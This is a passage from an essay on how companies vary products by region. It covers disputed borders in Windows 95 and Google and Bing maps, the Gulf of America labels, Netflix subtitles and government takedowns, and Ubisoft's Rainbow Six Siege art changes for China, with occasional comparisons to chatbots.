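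A gap in the rules is also harder to deal with in a model. When CLDR has no entry for a locale, the program uses a value that somebody wrote for the parent locale or the root, but when a company has written no rule for a country, the model falls back on what it learned in training, which may differ by country without anyone having chosen it. If a model had learned to answer Ukrainians from Russian sources, its developers would have no mapping to delete, and they would find the problem only by asking the same questions in Ukrainian and Russian and comparing the answers.

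## Disputed borders in Windows 95 and Google Maps

A list of countries can offer two names for a disputed place, as CLDR did for Macedonia, but a map has to draw the border in one place. Microsoft faced this problem with Windows 95 and mostly tried to keep one map that offended nobody, even if that meant removing features. Google instead shows different borders and names to users in different countries.

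### The time zone map in Windows 95

People setting up Windows 95 could choose their time zone by clicking on a world map, which then highlighted the zone. India's clocks are half an hour ahead of Pakistan's, so the edge of India's zone was also the border between the two countries. India, Pakistan and China all claim parts of Kashmir, and the map left the region out of India.

Microsoft employees have given at least three accounts of what followed. In an article on its own news site, Microsoft (2000) called the map a minor oversight by developers who had relied on United Nations maps that India did not recognize. In *Why isn't my time zone highlighted on the world map?*, Raymond Chen (2003) recalled that India required a government stamp on any map with an unfavorable border, to warn readers that the border was wrong, and that Microsoft had no way to stamp software. Tom Edwards, the company's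 senior geopolitical strategist, gave the third account in 2004. It survives in press reports, including one from the news site silicon.com that Joscelyne relayed in *MS owns up to locale glitches*.

| | Microsoft, 2000 | Chen, 2003 | Edwards, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the map showed | Jammu and Kashmir outside India | A disputed region as part of Pakistan | Kashmir in a different green from India: eight pixels out of 800,000 |
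| What India did | Demanded a correction before Windows 95 could go on sale | Threatened to ban all Microsoft software | Banned Windows 95 |
| What Microsoft did | Not stated | Made a special version for India | Recalled all 200,000 copies |
| Cost | Not stated | Not stated | "It cost millions" |

In all the accounts, the map showed Kashmir outside India and the Indian government would not accept it. The accounts differ on whether India imposed a ban or only threatened one, and only Edwards mentions a recall. Edwards told Microsoft's news site in 2000 that his team did not exist when it happened, so he was not a witness. His figure of 800,000 pixels for the map also looks wrong, because a standard screen of the time had only 307,200 (640 by 480). Nobody has published the figures behind "millions", which might include lost sales as well as the recall.

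Chen adds that Windows 95 had a second clickable map, for choosing a region. Peru and Ecuador fought a border war in early 1995, and Peru complained that Microsoft had drawn the border in the wrong place. Moving it would have brought an equally angry letter from Ecuador, so Microsoft removed the feature. It also removed the highlighting from the time zone map, apparently through the four-byte change that it accepted late in the release of Windows 95. Both features disappeared within months of the first release, even for users in countries with no stake in either dispute.

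### Microsoft's geopolitical team

By 2000 Edwards was running a Geopolitical Product Strategy team at Microsoft, which was selling products in more than 60 countries outside the United States. The team looked for mistakes in maps, flags, artwork and lists of countries. It called these mistakes bugs because it wanted developers to take them as seriously as crashes. It also kept a record of how to name sensitive places, told developers about local laws and tried to catch problems before they became expensive to correct.

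The team recommended neutral wording for everyone where it could. A company can include Taiwan in a list headed "country/region" without taking a position on whether Taiwan is a country, and the heading "capital/major city" similarly avoids the question of whether Jerusalem is a capital. If no neutral wording worked, Microsoft could make a separate version for the region, if sales justified the expense, or not sell the product there at all.

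Removing information can sometimes make maps neutral too. Microsoft removed the color coding from the map in Office 97 and sold 100,000 copies in India, according to *Geographic ignorance costs Microsoft* (Taipei Times, 2004), a report on a talk Edwards gave to geographers in Glasgow.

In the same talk, Edwards said that Microsoft settled such disputes entirely on commercial grounds. Turkey had arrested Microsoft employees because the company's maps showed Kurdistan as a separate entity. Microsoft then took Kurdistan off all its maps, including those for countries where showing it was legal. Edwards admitted that this offended Kurds, but Turkey was a much more important market. A separate version for Turkey would have limited the change to the country that demanded it, but Microsoft would have had to maintain that version too.

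The team could advise against a release but could not stop it. While reviewing a fighting game called *Kakuto Chojin*, Edwards noticed chanting that sounded Arabic, and a Muslim colleague identified it as the Koran. The Japanese developers had added it because they liked the sound. Edwards asked Microsoft to withdraw the game, but the company released it only in the United States, expecting nobody to notice. The game still reached people in Saudi Arabia, whose government protested three months later, and Microsoft withdrew it worldwide.

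### How MapWatch compared 250 versions of the map

An online map makes separate versions much cheaper, because the company can choose which image its servers send each time somebody opens the map. Google said in 2010 that it ran 32 versions of its world map. It had good reason to, because Indian law requires maps to show Arunachal Pradesh, a state in India's northeast, as Indian, and Chinese law requires them to show it as Chinese.

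Google did not publish a list of the differences, so Soeller, Karahalios and colleagues (2016) built a system called MapWatch to find them. Online maps consist of tiles, square images that a browser fits together. Google lets developers request any tile as it appears in a given country. Every week from January 2015, MapWatch requested the whole world under each of 250 country and territory codes, at a scale of about 87 kilometers to the centimeter. A crawl of Google Maps collected 156,060 tiles and took six days, because Google limits how fast developers can request them. A crawl of Microsoft's Bing Maps collected 65,280 tiles in two and a half days.

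For each tile, a program calculated a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the image file changes. If the hashes for the German and Indian versions of a tile differed, users in those countries were seeing different images. The researchers checked the mismatches from the first crawl by hand. They found 15 places on Google Maps and nine on Bing where the borders differed. Most of the other mismatches were in the names of cities and provinces.

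Updates were harder to check. By September 2015 Google had changed 8,283 tiles and Bing 612, mostly to make edits such as redrawing a lake or moving a city slightly. The researchers tried ignoring tiles in which few pixels had changed, but nearly every updated tile had many changed pixels. They also tried using text-recognition software to set aside tiles where only a name had changed, but it read the maps poorly.

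The researchers paid people to compare map tiles through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks. Each task contained 11 pairs of tiles and paid 85 cents. For each pair, the worker watched an animation that switched between two versions of a tile and answered whether a border had changed. One pair in each task contained a known border change, and the researchers rejected the task if the worker missed it. Three workers judged each new pair, and the researchers checked any pair that at least one worker had marked. Each month, this cost about $298 and took an hour and a half of the researchers' time.

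The workers marked 425 of 4,914 pairs, and 127 of those contained real border changes. Soeller and colleagues estimated the workers' accuracy at about 98 percent from a random sample of 200 pairs. But none of the 200 pairs contained a border change, so the sample could reveal false alarms but not missed changes.

### Seven disputes and a test on Ascension Island

Over nine months MapWatch found seven disputes in which at least one of the two companies showed some users a different border:

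| Disputed area | Map | What some users saw | What everyone else saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arunachal Pradesh | Google and Bing | India's claim in India, China's claim in China | A third version |
| Kashmir and Aksai Chin | Google and Bing | India's claim in India, China's claim in China | A third version |
| Crimea | Google | A solid border with Ukraine in Russia, no border in Ukraine | A dashed border |
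| South China Sea | Google | China's ten-dash line, in China | No line |
| South Ossetia | Google | A border around it, in the Russian, Ukrainian and Ascension Island versions | No border |
| Western Sahara | Bing | No border with Morocco, in Morocco | A dashed border |
| Argentina's claim in Antarctica | Bing | The borders of the claim, in Argentina | No borders |

China covered about 21 percent more area in the Chinese version of Google Maps than in the other versions, mostly because of the line around the South China Sea.

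Google added a border around South Ossetia in May 2015, while MapWatch was running. South Ossetia had broken away from Georgia with Russian support, and it had signed a treaty of alliance with Russia that March. The border appeared in the versions of the map for Russia, Ukraine and Ascension Island, a British territory in the South Atlantic with fewer than 1,000 residents and no part in the dispute.

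The researchers found in their records that 62 percent of Google's border updates had appeared first in the Ascension Island version. They suspect that Google tested changes there before releasing them elsewhere, and chose the island because its code, AC, comes first alphabetically. Google has not confirmed this, but it would be a sensible precaution because hardly anyone would see a mistake there. Google could use such a test to check whether a new border appeared correctly on the map, but not whether it appeared only to the intended users, such as those in Russia but not those in Georgia.

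MapWatch had a similar gap. It requested tiles by country code, which shows what Google has prepared for a country but not what a particular person there receives. The researchers' contacts in China, who used an internet provider based in Hong Kong, saw the Hong Kong version. Two people in the same building in China could therefore see different borders. MapWatch could also miss borders shorter than about 50 kilometers because of the scale it used.

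An AI company could copy much of this method by sending a chatbot the same questions from many countries and comparing the answers. Comparing hashes would not work, however, because a chatbot usually words its answer differently each time, whereas Google's servers send an identical image until someone changes it. Almost every pair of answers would look like a mismatch, and a person or another model would have to judge whether the answers differed in meaning.

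### The Gulf of America

In January 2025, on the first day of his second term, President Trump ordered the US government to rename the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America. Officials changed the entry in the Geographic Names Information System, the federal register of place names, and Google changed its map in February. It now shows three labels:

- Users in the United States see "Gulf of America".
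- Users in Mexico see "Gulf of Mexico".
- Everyone else sees "Gulf of Mexico (Gulf of America)".

These labels follow a general rule that the German broadcaster DW quoted from Google's statement. When countries have different official names for a place, users in each country see the one their country uses, and everyone else sees both. Google had long varied the names of other seas by country. In 2015, Soeller and colleagues noticed that users in 13 Arab countries saw "Arabian Gulf" while users elsewhere saw "Persian Gulf". *Mexico Sues Google Over “Gulf of America” Label on US Maps* (Duran, 2025) reports that Google later showed both names to users outside the region.

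Google has to work out a user's country before it can decide which label to show. Google's *Gulf of America name change in the U.S.* explains that the phone app uses information from the phone's operating system, including the SIM card, the mobile network and the locale. In a web browser, Google uses the region the user chose in Google Search settings, or the device's location if the user hasn't chosen one.

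Google's explanation does not cover what happens when these signals conflict. An American tourist in Cancún might have an American SIM card, a phone set to US English and a connection to a Mexican network. A wrong guess does little harm when it changes only the name of a sea, but it would matter more if a chatbot used the same signals to decide whether Italy's ban on publishing opinion polls applied to a user.

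Mexico objected to how much of the gulf Google had renamed. Trump's order, as quoted in Mexico News Daily's *Sheinbaum*, applied the new name to "the U.S. Continental Shelf area" off the coasts of five states, but Google's American map uses it for the whole gulf. Claudia Sheinbaum, Mexico's president, asked Google to keep "Gulf of Mexico" for the waters belonging to Mexico and Cuba. This would require two labels on the American map, each covering part of the gulf. As with Microsoft's browser choice screen, the scope of the regional rule differed between the legal text and the product. Google could, however, cite the federal register, which had changed the name of the gulf.

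Google refused. CBS News' *Mexico says it's suing Google for labeling Gulf of Mexico* reported that Cris Turner, its vice president for government affairs, wrote to the Mexican government that the company was applying its map policies "impartially and consistently across all regions". AP's *Mexico awaits new response from Google on dispute over Gulf of Mexico* (2025) reported that in February 2025 Mexico was still waiting for another reply before going to court. On May 9 Sheinbaum announced that Mexico had sued, but Mexico News Daily's *Mexico sues Google over ‘Gulf of America’ renaming* (2025) noted that she did not say where or when. She also mentioned a preliminary ruling without describing it. Nobody appears to have reported a later decision.

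Google applied the same rule in August 2026, after Trump ordered Lake Ontario renamed "Lake America". *Lake Ontario is now 'Lake America' on Google Maps* (Mehta, 2026) reported that within about a week, users in the United States saw the new name while Canadians still saw the old one. Users outside North America see both names, according to *Google maps changes Lake Ontario to 'Lake America' for U.S. users* (Desai and Wilson, 2026). TechRadar's *'Beyond ridiculous'* reported that Google answered its critics by saying it was following its existing policy.

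With a fixed rule, Google doesn't have to judge every dispute separately, and its decisions are easier to predict. The rule also lets a government change what its citizens see on Google Maps by changing an entry in its register.

### Whether hidden differences make disputes worse

Soeller and colleagues argue that showing people different borders without telling them may aggravate disputes between countries. An Indian user and a Chinese user each see a map that agrees with their own government, and neither is told about the other map. The researchers want companies to disclose how they decide which borders to show and to give every user some control over which version they see. Google has done something like this in Google Earth, which distinguished four kinds of border, including disputed and provisional ones, and offered 17 lines of explanation about Arunachal Pradesh.

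Google's rule for names doesn't answer the objection, because it shows both names to the people with the least at stake. Someone in France can see from the map that the gulf's name is disputed, while Americans and Mexicans each see only their own country's name for it. Anyone using the map in a browser can choose another region in the Search settings, but people who don't know that the labels differ have no reason to try.

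The claim that this makes disputes worse is plausible but untested. MapWatch recorded what the maps showed but did not measure users' beliefs. Official maps also disagreed long before the internet. For decades, India and Pakistan each printed maps showing all of Kashmir as their own. But online maps change faster. Google redrew borders one or two months after the events in Crimea and South Ossetia, while some print publishers took 19 to 21 months to change Crimea's.

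The companies' main defense is that no single map would be legal everywhere. Many countries prohibit maps that show a border is disputed, which rules out even a dashed line with a note about the dispute. A company that wants to offer its map in both India and China has to make two versions or leave something out. Quinn and Tucker (2017), in *How geopolitical conflict shapes the mass-produced online map*, found that mapmakers do both, despite claiming to be neutral and to show what is actually on the ground. Even OpenStreetMap, which volunteers edit, sometimes shows one side's version for a while after a supporter of that side changes the map.

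That defense is strong for Arunachal Pradesh, but it does not explain all the differences. Google showed Chinese users their government's line in the South China Sea even though it had pulled its services out of China in 2010, while Microsoft, which had extensive business there, did not show the line. Bing removed the border of Western Sahara for Moroccans, and Google didn't. Trump's order renaming the gulf instructed the Secretary of the Interior and did not legally require private companies to use the new name. The Associated Press kept the old name, and the administration restricted its access to parts of the White House, so a company might have had commercial or political reasons to comply.

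Even where the law dictates how a border is drawn, a company can usually disclose that its maps differ. Google could publish a list of the places affected, what users in each country see, and whether the reason is a law or company policy. The list would resemble the file that stores regional settings in Windows. Where a country prohibits any mention of a dispute, Google might have to leave a notice about it off the map there, but people elsewhere could still read the list. OpenAI has already promised to show a similar notice in ChatGPT when the law requires it to omit something.

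## Netflix: subtitles, style guides and government removals

Netflix hires outside firms to make many of its language versions. By early 2020 it could dub and subtitle in more than 40 languages, according to its *2019 Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) Report* (2020), a yearly report for investors. The video is usually the same everywhere, but each language has its own subtitle file and sometimes its own soundtrack. Viewers expect a character's nickname to stay the same throughout a series, even though different translators may work on different seasons.

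### Templates, style guides and locked names

A subtitler usually starts from a template, a subtitle file already timed to the picture, checked and annotated. Netflix's *Subtitle Template Timed Text Style Guide* allows templates in a "pivot" language, often English. A Polish translator who knows no Korean can then subtitle a Korean series from the English template. Netflix doesn't have to find a Korean translator for every language, but a mistake in the English can spread to all the versions made from it.

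English also leaves out information that other languages need. A French translator has to decide whether two characters call each other *tu* or *vous*, but English uses "you" for both. Netflix therefore requires translators to keep a formality table, which records how characters address each other, and a list of names and phrases.

Netflix's *Timed Text Style Guide* contains the rules for all languages. A subtitle has at most two lines and stays on screen for between five-sixths of a second and seven seconds. Translators must leave sums of money in the original currency, so a debt of a million won in Korean dialogue is still a million won in the German subtitles. They may replace an unfamiliar brand with a generic term, but not with a competitor's brand.

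Each language also has its own guide, which adds to the general rules or makes exceptions to them, much as a CLDR locale overrides its parent. For example, subtitles in French and most other languages must be centered at the top or bottom of the screen, but Japanese subtitles may also run vertically. If a shot has a street sign at the bottom and a caption at the top, the French subtitler has to cover one of them, while the Japanese subtitler may be able to use the side of the screen. The general guide mentions this exception and refers translators to Netflix's *Japanese Timed Text Style Guide*, which also specifies the required file format. Netflix added vertical positioning in May 2016 and recorded it in a public change log.

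Names go into a database called the Key Names and Phrases tool. *Key Names and Phrases (KNP) Terminology Tool*, a help page from Keywords, which supplies translators to Netflix, explains that the database covers subtitles, menus and marketing. Once someone enters a translation, it is locked for that language. Keywords' *General Target Language Translation Guidelines* tells translators who want to change a locked translation to ask their Netflix contact, then record a reason from a short list that includes spelling, reading speed and lip sync.

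The lock stops a new translator from renaming a character in season three. A poorly chosen name from season one is also likely to stay, because changing it takes approval and viewers already know it.

### Outside firms and quality checks

Netflix chooses its dubbing studios by invitation. *How to become a Netflix dubbing provider*, an article on the translation news site Slator, reported 194 approved studios in 51 countries in September 2022. Netflix requires these studios to use its own software for source material, quality reports and the list of names. Subtitlers work in another Netflix tool, Originator. Requiring its own tools gives Netflix more control than a style guide alone would, because studios in Warsaw and Seoul work from the same list of names.

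The vendors also check their own work. Keywords' *Localization QC (Loc QC)* describes a language review in which the reviewer must classify each correction, and Keywords admits that choosing the right category can be hard. The company sends its translators weekly quality reports and teaches them to search Originator for patterns that reveal formatting mistakes.

Netflix holds approved vendors accountable for every error that the Korea Media Rating Board, a government body, flags in Korean subtitles. Its help page for these vendors, *I'm an NPFP. What do I need to know*, also tells them to double-check the spelling of foreign names and to list the honorific tone that characters use with each other.

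An AI company that hires people in many countries to write or grade training examples could borrow most of this, but its reviewers would have a harder job because a chatbot writes its answers after they have finished. A Netflix reviewer can read every line a viewer will see.

### "ChatGPT said" in German subtitles

Machine translation makes it easier for a vendor to skip work that its client is paying for. On July 1, 2025, a viewer noticed that a line in the German subtitles of *Necronomico and the Cosmic Horror Show*, a new series on the anime streaming service Crunchyroll, began with "ChatGPT said". Engadget's *Crunchyroll blames third-party vendor for AI subtitle mess* confirmed the line and found that the English subtitles were not much better. Nwaenie's *Crunchyroll Investigates Controversial ChatGPT AI Subtitles, Which Violated Its Agreement With Vendor* reported mistakes in grammar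 and in the names of characters and places.

Crunchyroll's contract with the vendor prohibited AI-generated subtitles, and its president, Rahul Purini, had told fans earlier that year that the company would use AI only for non-creative work, according to MultiLingual's *Crunchyroll Faces Backlash Over AI-Generated Subtitles Gone Wrong*. The episode still reached viewers, so either nobody at Crunchyroll read the German subtitles before release or whoever did missed an obvious mistake.

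Anime News Network reported that the words "ChatGPT said" were gone by July 2. Crunchyroll opened an investigation and said it was working to correct the error. Deleting the words removed the evidence that a machine had written the line but did not improve the translation.

The case is weak evidence about how well AI translates, especially now that models have improved so much, but it is better evidence about how subtitles are checked. A search for "ChatGPT" would have found this line in seconds. Only a German speaker comparing the file with the Japanese could have judged the rest, and banning AI in a contract does not fund that work.

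### "Roma" in two kinds of Spanish

Alfonso Cuarón's film *Roma* is set in Mexico City in the 1970s, and its characters speak Mexican Spanish and Mixtec, an indigenous language. For viewers in Spain, Netflix added subtitles in the Spanish of Spain. Marshall (2019) reported in *Mamá to Madre?* that the subtitles changed even *mamá*, which Spaniards also use, to *madre*. Cuarón told the newspaper *El País* that the subtitles were "parochial, ignorant and offensive to Spaniards themselves", and Netflix withdrew them on January 9, 2019.

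There was some reason to provide subtitles, since hardly anyone in Spain understands Mixtec. The BBC's *'Ignorant and offensive!' The subtext of subtitles* reported that Netflix and the film's Spanish distributors also seemed to fear that audiences would miss differences in the Spanish. Gómez, writing for an association of translators, argued that clients in Spain want dialogue whose syntax and concepts suit Spanish viewers. The translator was harassed on social media for the subtitles, but had probably done what the client asked.

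Cuarón had written the dialogue and cared about how it sounded, so he was a good judge of what the subtitles lost, though less of an authority on whether people in Spain could follow the dialogue without subtitles. Netflix could have tested this by showing a few scenes to viewers in Madrid and asking what they had understood, but neither side seems to have cited such a test.

The change from *mamá* to *madre* is hard to defend, because it didn't help anyone understand the dialogue. The subtitler could have kept the Mexican wording except for words that Spaniards were unlikely to know. Netflix instead replaced the "European Spanish" menu option with "Spanish", which transcribes what the actors say and still helps viewers who find the accent difficult.

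### "Squid Game" and its two English texts

*Squid Game*, a South Korean drama, became Netflix's most-watched series in 2021. Youngmi Mayer, a Korean American comedian, complained in a video that the English translation had lost the meaning of the dialogue. NBC Philadelphia reported that the video drew more than 10 million views.

The Korea Times (2021) noted that her examples came from the closed captions for the English dub. Netflix's English subtitles translated the Korean dialogue, while the captions, meant for deaf viewers, were based on the script for English-speaking voice actors, who have to fit their words to the Korean actors' lip movements. In its current guide for US English, Netflix still tells captioners to match the dub as closely as reading speed and timing allow.

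The Daily Beast compared one line from Han Mi-nyeo, a player trying to persuade others to take her onto their team:

| English text | What Han Mi-nyeo says |
|---|---|
| Closed captions | "I'm not a genius, but I still got it work[ed] out" |
| Subtitles | "I never bothered to study, but I'm unbelievably smart" |

The subtitles are clearly closer, but Mayer was still unhappy after watching with them. In her version, the character is very smart and never got the chance to study. "Never bothered" makes not studying sound like the character's choice, which matters in a drama about poverty.

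A translator replied in The Japan Times (2021) that Mayer had judged an adaptation, not the translation, and that the latter was not botched. The translator was right that the two texts had different purposes, but matching captions to a voice actor's lips doesn't help a deaf viewer. Primetimer's *It should matter that Squid Game's English closed-caption subtitles aren't accurate* relays Jeva Lange's point that America has 36 million deaf and hard-of-hearing people, some of whom may get the captions by default. They could switch to the subtitles, but would usually lose the descriptions of sounds.

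Mayer could hear what was missing, the translator could explain the constraints, and deaf viewers were the best judges of whether the captions served them. A viewer who knew only English could judge whether the lines sounded natural, and might well have given the captions a perfect score. The same problem arises if an AI company asks people in Japan to grade only its Japanese answers. They can tell whether an answer reads well, but not whether the English answer to the same question contains a warning that the Japanese one lacks.

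### Removing one episode in one country

On October 28, 2018, Netflix released an episode of the comedy show *Patriot Act with Hasan Minhaj* in which Minhaj criticized the Saudi crown prince over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. In December the Saudi communications regulator sent Netflix a legal notice invoking a cybercrime law. According to PEN America, a group that defends free expression, the law makes it a crime to publish material that harms public order, religious values, public morals or privacy. Those terms could cover almost any political satire. Fortune (2019) reported that Netflix then removed the episode in Saudi Arabia, citing "a valid legal request".

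Reed Hastings, then the chief executive, defended the decision. Tubefilter (2020) quotes him as saying that Netflix was "not in the news business" and was "not trying to do 'truth to power.'"

Removing an episode in one country is technically easy for Netflix because its catalog already varies by country. It may have the right to show a film in France but not in Canada, so its systems must record where each title is available and determine each viewer's country. A government removal probably uses the same controls. Netflix can make an episode unavailable in Saudi Arabia without editing the video or changing any other country's catalog.

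According to Axios' *Netflix reveals its 9 government takedown requests* (2020), Netflix first tries to keep a title available, but removes it if they can't reach an agreement and the government demands removal in writing. Netflix treats a written demand as a legal one, so a regulator's letter can be the legal basis for a removal, with no court involved.

### What Netflix discloses about removals

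Netflix published its first list in February 2020, with nine titles since its launch, and has reported removals every year since. A selection shows how much the entries vary:

| Title and year | Country | What Netflix removed | Agency | Reason on Netflix's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Bridge*, 2015 | New Zealand | The film | Film and Video Labeling Body | Classified as "objectionable" |
| *Patriot Act*, 2019 | Saudi Arabia | One episode | Communication and Information Technology Commission | None |
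| *Pine Gap*, 2021 | Vietnam | The whole series | Ministry of Information and Communication | None |
| *Pine Gap*, 2021 | Philippines | Two episodes | Movie & Television Review and Classification Board | None |
| *Thanksgiving*, 2024 | Vietnam | The film | Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism | Refused certification |

The governments of Vietnam and the Philippines objected to a map in *Pine Gap*, an Australian spy drama, that showed China's claim to the South China Sea. Netflix removed the whole series in Vietnam but only two episodes in the Philippines. Its *2021 SASB Report* (2023) names the agencies and episodes but does not mention the map, so readers can see what Netflix removed in each country but not why.

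Vietnam (14), Singapore (10) and Turkey (7) account for most of the 37 titles on Netflix's lists of removals. These counts exclude 2023 and treat a series or any part of it as one title. Six of Singapore's ten titles were about cannabis or psychedelic drugs, including two listed in Netflix's *2020 Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) Report* (2021).

Netflix does not count removals consistently from year to year. It reports totals of 7, 3, 3, 5 and 4 for 2021 to 2025. The 2024 total counts five entries, which cover ten titles, including five removed in Vietnam that share one entry. The 2025 total counts four titles, which Netflix listed in two entries. Counted by title, removals fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, while the reported totals fell from five to four.

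Netflix also reports that it complied with 100 percent of requests. But its recent lists contain only "the requests we complied with", so the percentage may be true by definition. The public would not know if Netflix talked a regulator out of a demand. The lists also don't show which titles Netflix never offered in a country because it expected trouble there.

An AI company could publish a better list by adding the reason for each demand and the number of demands it refused. Removing the content would be harder, since a chatbot has no separate file about Khashoggi's murder to switch off. A filter that blocked his name would also block questions about his journalism, and it would miss an answer about "the Saudi columnist killed in Istanbul".

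## Rainbow Six Siege: an attempt to replace regional versions with one

In 2018 the French game company Ubisoft planned to change some of the artwork in *Rainbow Six Siege*, an online shooting game in which two teams of five fight over a building. The changes would apply to every player worldwide so that Ubisoft could sell the game in one more country. Netflix, by contrast, can withdraw a title in one country without changing its catalog elsewhere.

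That country was China. Tencent, the largest Chinese game publisher, had bought 5 percent of Ubisoft in March 2018, and Ubisoft's chief executive said then that the company would use the relationship to do more business in China, according to GamesBeat's *Rainbow Six*.

### One build for everyone

On November 2, 2018, Ubisoft's *Aesthetic Changes in Y3S4* (2018) told players that the next season of the game would bring changes to maps and icons. The post mentioned an expansion into "Asian territories" and did not name China. It promised that play would stay the same, and it ended with pictures of the changes. Valens (2018), in *Rainbow Six Siege’s Aesthetic Changes Highlight Challenges Developers Face*, went through them:

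- The icon for killing an opponent at close range changed from a knife to a fist.
- The skull that announced a death became a torso marked with an X.
- Beer bottles replaced slot machines.
- The blood on a painting disappeared.
- A neon sign of a stripper became a neon sign of a woman's hand.

Ubisoft mainly wanted to avoid duplicated work. With two builds (finished, runnable versions of the program), developers would have to do some jobs twice. For example, they might have to draw a new bar with slot machines for one build and without them for the other, then test both. Ubisoft argued that with a single build, developers would do the work once and could fix problems faster, and every future change would already comply with the rules it was working toward. It did not estimate the saving. Microsoft wanted a single worldwide binary for similar reasons, but it kept each country's wording in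 separate files, whereas Ubisoft wanted the content to be the same everywhere too.

Hours after the post, a Ubisoft community manager explained on Reddit that there would be a second build after all, because some elements could not be the same worldwide. Gadgets 360 quotes the clarification. The second build would be locked to its region and cut off from the worldwide servers, and players could not get around this with a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location. PC Gamer's *Rainbow Six Siege review bombed amid China censorship backlash* explains that the build was for bigger changes that would affect play.

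So Ubisoft was going to maintain two builds anyway. Sharing the artwork would have saved some drawing and checking, but it would still have had to compile, test and fix a Chinese version every season. Ubisoft was asking players outside China to give something up for only part of the saving the post had described.

Chinese law also probably didn't require all of the changes. Valens notes that China doesn't necessarily ban skeletons in games, but publishers often remove them in case an official finds them disrespectful and holds up the license. Ubisoft was therefore changing the game worldwide based on its own cautious guess about what Chinese regulators would accept. China had also stopped licensing new games earlier that year while it reorganized the agencies responsible, and it had not yet resumed.

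### Eighteen days of complaints

Players posted almost 1,500 negative reviews on Steam, the main online store for PC games, within about three days. On Reddit, one hostile post got more than 28,000 upvotes. The community manager's explanation of the plan on Reddit got over 7,000 downvotes, according to Prima Games' *Ubisoft's Removal Of Rainbow Six*, an opinion piece arguing that the players were exaggerating.

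Some of the anger was about China in general and some was abusive, but it also included a reasonable complaint. Lahti, in *Ubisoft walks back Rainbow Six Siege art changes following fan backlash*, quotes a Canadian who objected to playing "at the mercy of a dictatorship halfway around the world". Kotaku relayed another player's point that everyone would be worse off so that the studio could save itself work. Valens added that people who bought the game in 2015 had no reason to expect Ubisoft to alter it three years later to suit another country's censors.

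Several professional players didn't care. PC Gamer quotes Fabian, captain of the top team G2, as saying that players were losing slot machines and bloodstains they had never noticed. He was probably right that the changes mattered little in a match, although MCV's *Ubisoft reverts decision to adjust Rainbow Six Siege’s art and visuals* reported that some players disagreed. Reviews and upvotes come from the people who feel most strongly, so they don't show what most players thought, but they were enough to worry Ubisoft just before a new season.

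On November 20, Ubisoft's *Update on the Aesthetic Changes coming with Y3S4* (2018) announced that the company would reverse all the changes. The artwork was already in the new season's build, so removing it was another late change, and a plan meant to reduce work had now created extra work twice. Ubisoft warned that the season might be late or unstable because its testers had less time, and asked players to be patient if some of the new artwork remained for a while.

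The post did not explain what would happen to the Chinese version. Futter (2018), in *Ubisoft returns risque art to Rainbow Six Siege in most markets*, took this to mean that Ubisoft would now keep separate artwork as well, and warned that Ubisoft would break Chinese rules if a developer copied a Western map into the Chinese build with its slot machines still on the wall. Shared artwork would have made this mistake impossible.

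### The Chinese version, eight years later

*Rainbow Six Siege hoping for China release with help from Tencent* (GINX TV) reported that in 2019 a Ubisoft manager responsible for competitive play was still calling China a "huge step" for the game, and said the company would be careful about how it got there. *Rainbow Six Siege, Marvel Rivals Receive Game Approval in China* (Chen, 2024) reported that China's regulator had approved the game in August 2024, and TechNode (2026) reported an approval in January 2026. Neither report explains why there were two approvals.

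In June 2026, Ubisoft and Tencent ran a seven-day test of a separate Chinese version with seven maps and 46 characters, according to TechNode (2026). Ubisoft develops the game, while Tencent publishes it and handles the translation and Chinese voices. A local partner therefore now does part of the work that Ubisoft had wanted to avoid.

*《彩虹六号：攻势》国服技术首测试玩报告* (D.哈卡, 2026), a review by someone who played the test, notes changes to some of the map artwork and to the blood spatter when a character is hit, but says that neither made much difference. Its complaints are about the international version. Players in China had to use a paid or free "accelerator" service to get a usable connection, and couldn't easily type Chinese in the chat window. The separate version connects directly and has Chinese names for the characters. One reviewer's week with a limited test is thin evidence, but it suggests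 that a regional version can give people things they want along with the restrictions.

The Chinese version also seems to keep up with the international one. A second test, which began on September 15 and was due to end on October 29, used the season then current worldwide, according to 3DM's *《彩虹六号：攻势》国服攻坚测试，正式开启* (2026). 3DM's *《彩虹六号：攻势》国服「攻坚测试」定档9月15日* (2026) reports that the companies had still not set a launch date when they announced the test in August.

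The decision to keep separate artwork should not be blamed for the eight-year wait. The licensing freeze came before the reversal, and the regulators might have taken just as long over a game with beer bottles on the wall.

### Who pays under each arrangement

Any company that meets a stricter rule in one region has roughly the choice that Ubisoft had:

| | Apply the strictest rule everywhere | Keep a separate version | Keep one program with regional overrides |
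|---|---|---|---|
| Work for the company | Makes and tests the content once | Builds, tests and repairs each version | Records each exception and tests it in every region |
| Users in the strict region | Get the same product as everyone else | May be cut off from users elsewhere, and may get updates late | Get the restricted content, with updates at the same time as everyone else |
| Users elsewhere | Lose things that are legal where they live | Lose nothing directly | Lose nothing unless an override leaks |
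| Likely failure | Other regions' users object, or restrictions pile up | The version falls behind or closes | An override disappears or reaches the wrong people |

Applying the strictest rule everywhere saves the company money, but it restricts users in countries that don't have the rule. This is tolerable when there is only one restriction and it is trivial. A chatbot that applied Italy's ban on pre-election polls to everyone would refuse to give Americans any polls for the last two weeks of a presidential campaign. Each additional country with a strict rule on another subject would add another restriction for everyone.

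Sometimes there is no strictest rule to apply, as with the conflicting Indian and Chinese laws on maps of Arunachal Pradesh.

When a strict region gets a separate version, the people there carry more of the risk. Tencent had a license to publish a mobile version of *PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds*, a popular South Korean shooting game. Global Voices (2019) reported that Chinese regulators said the game violated socialist values and harmed young people, and refused Tencent the license it needed to make money from it. In May 2019 Tencent withdrew the game in China and released a patriotic lookalike, which Fortune (2019) called "a tidy piece of propaganda". Players in other countries kept the original.

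A publisher can also shut down a separate version. Tencent launched a Chinese version of another Ubisoft shooter, *The Division 2*, in November 2023, and is due to shut it down on December 14, 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Tencent to Shut Down Ubisoft’s 'The Division 2' China Servers in December* (2026) reports that players with unspent game currency or a current subscription pass can exchange them for items in other Tencent games. This exchange doesn't compensate players for the three years they may have spent building up a character.

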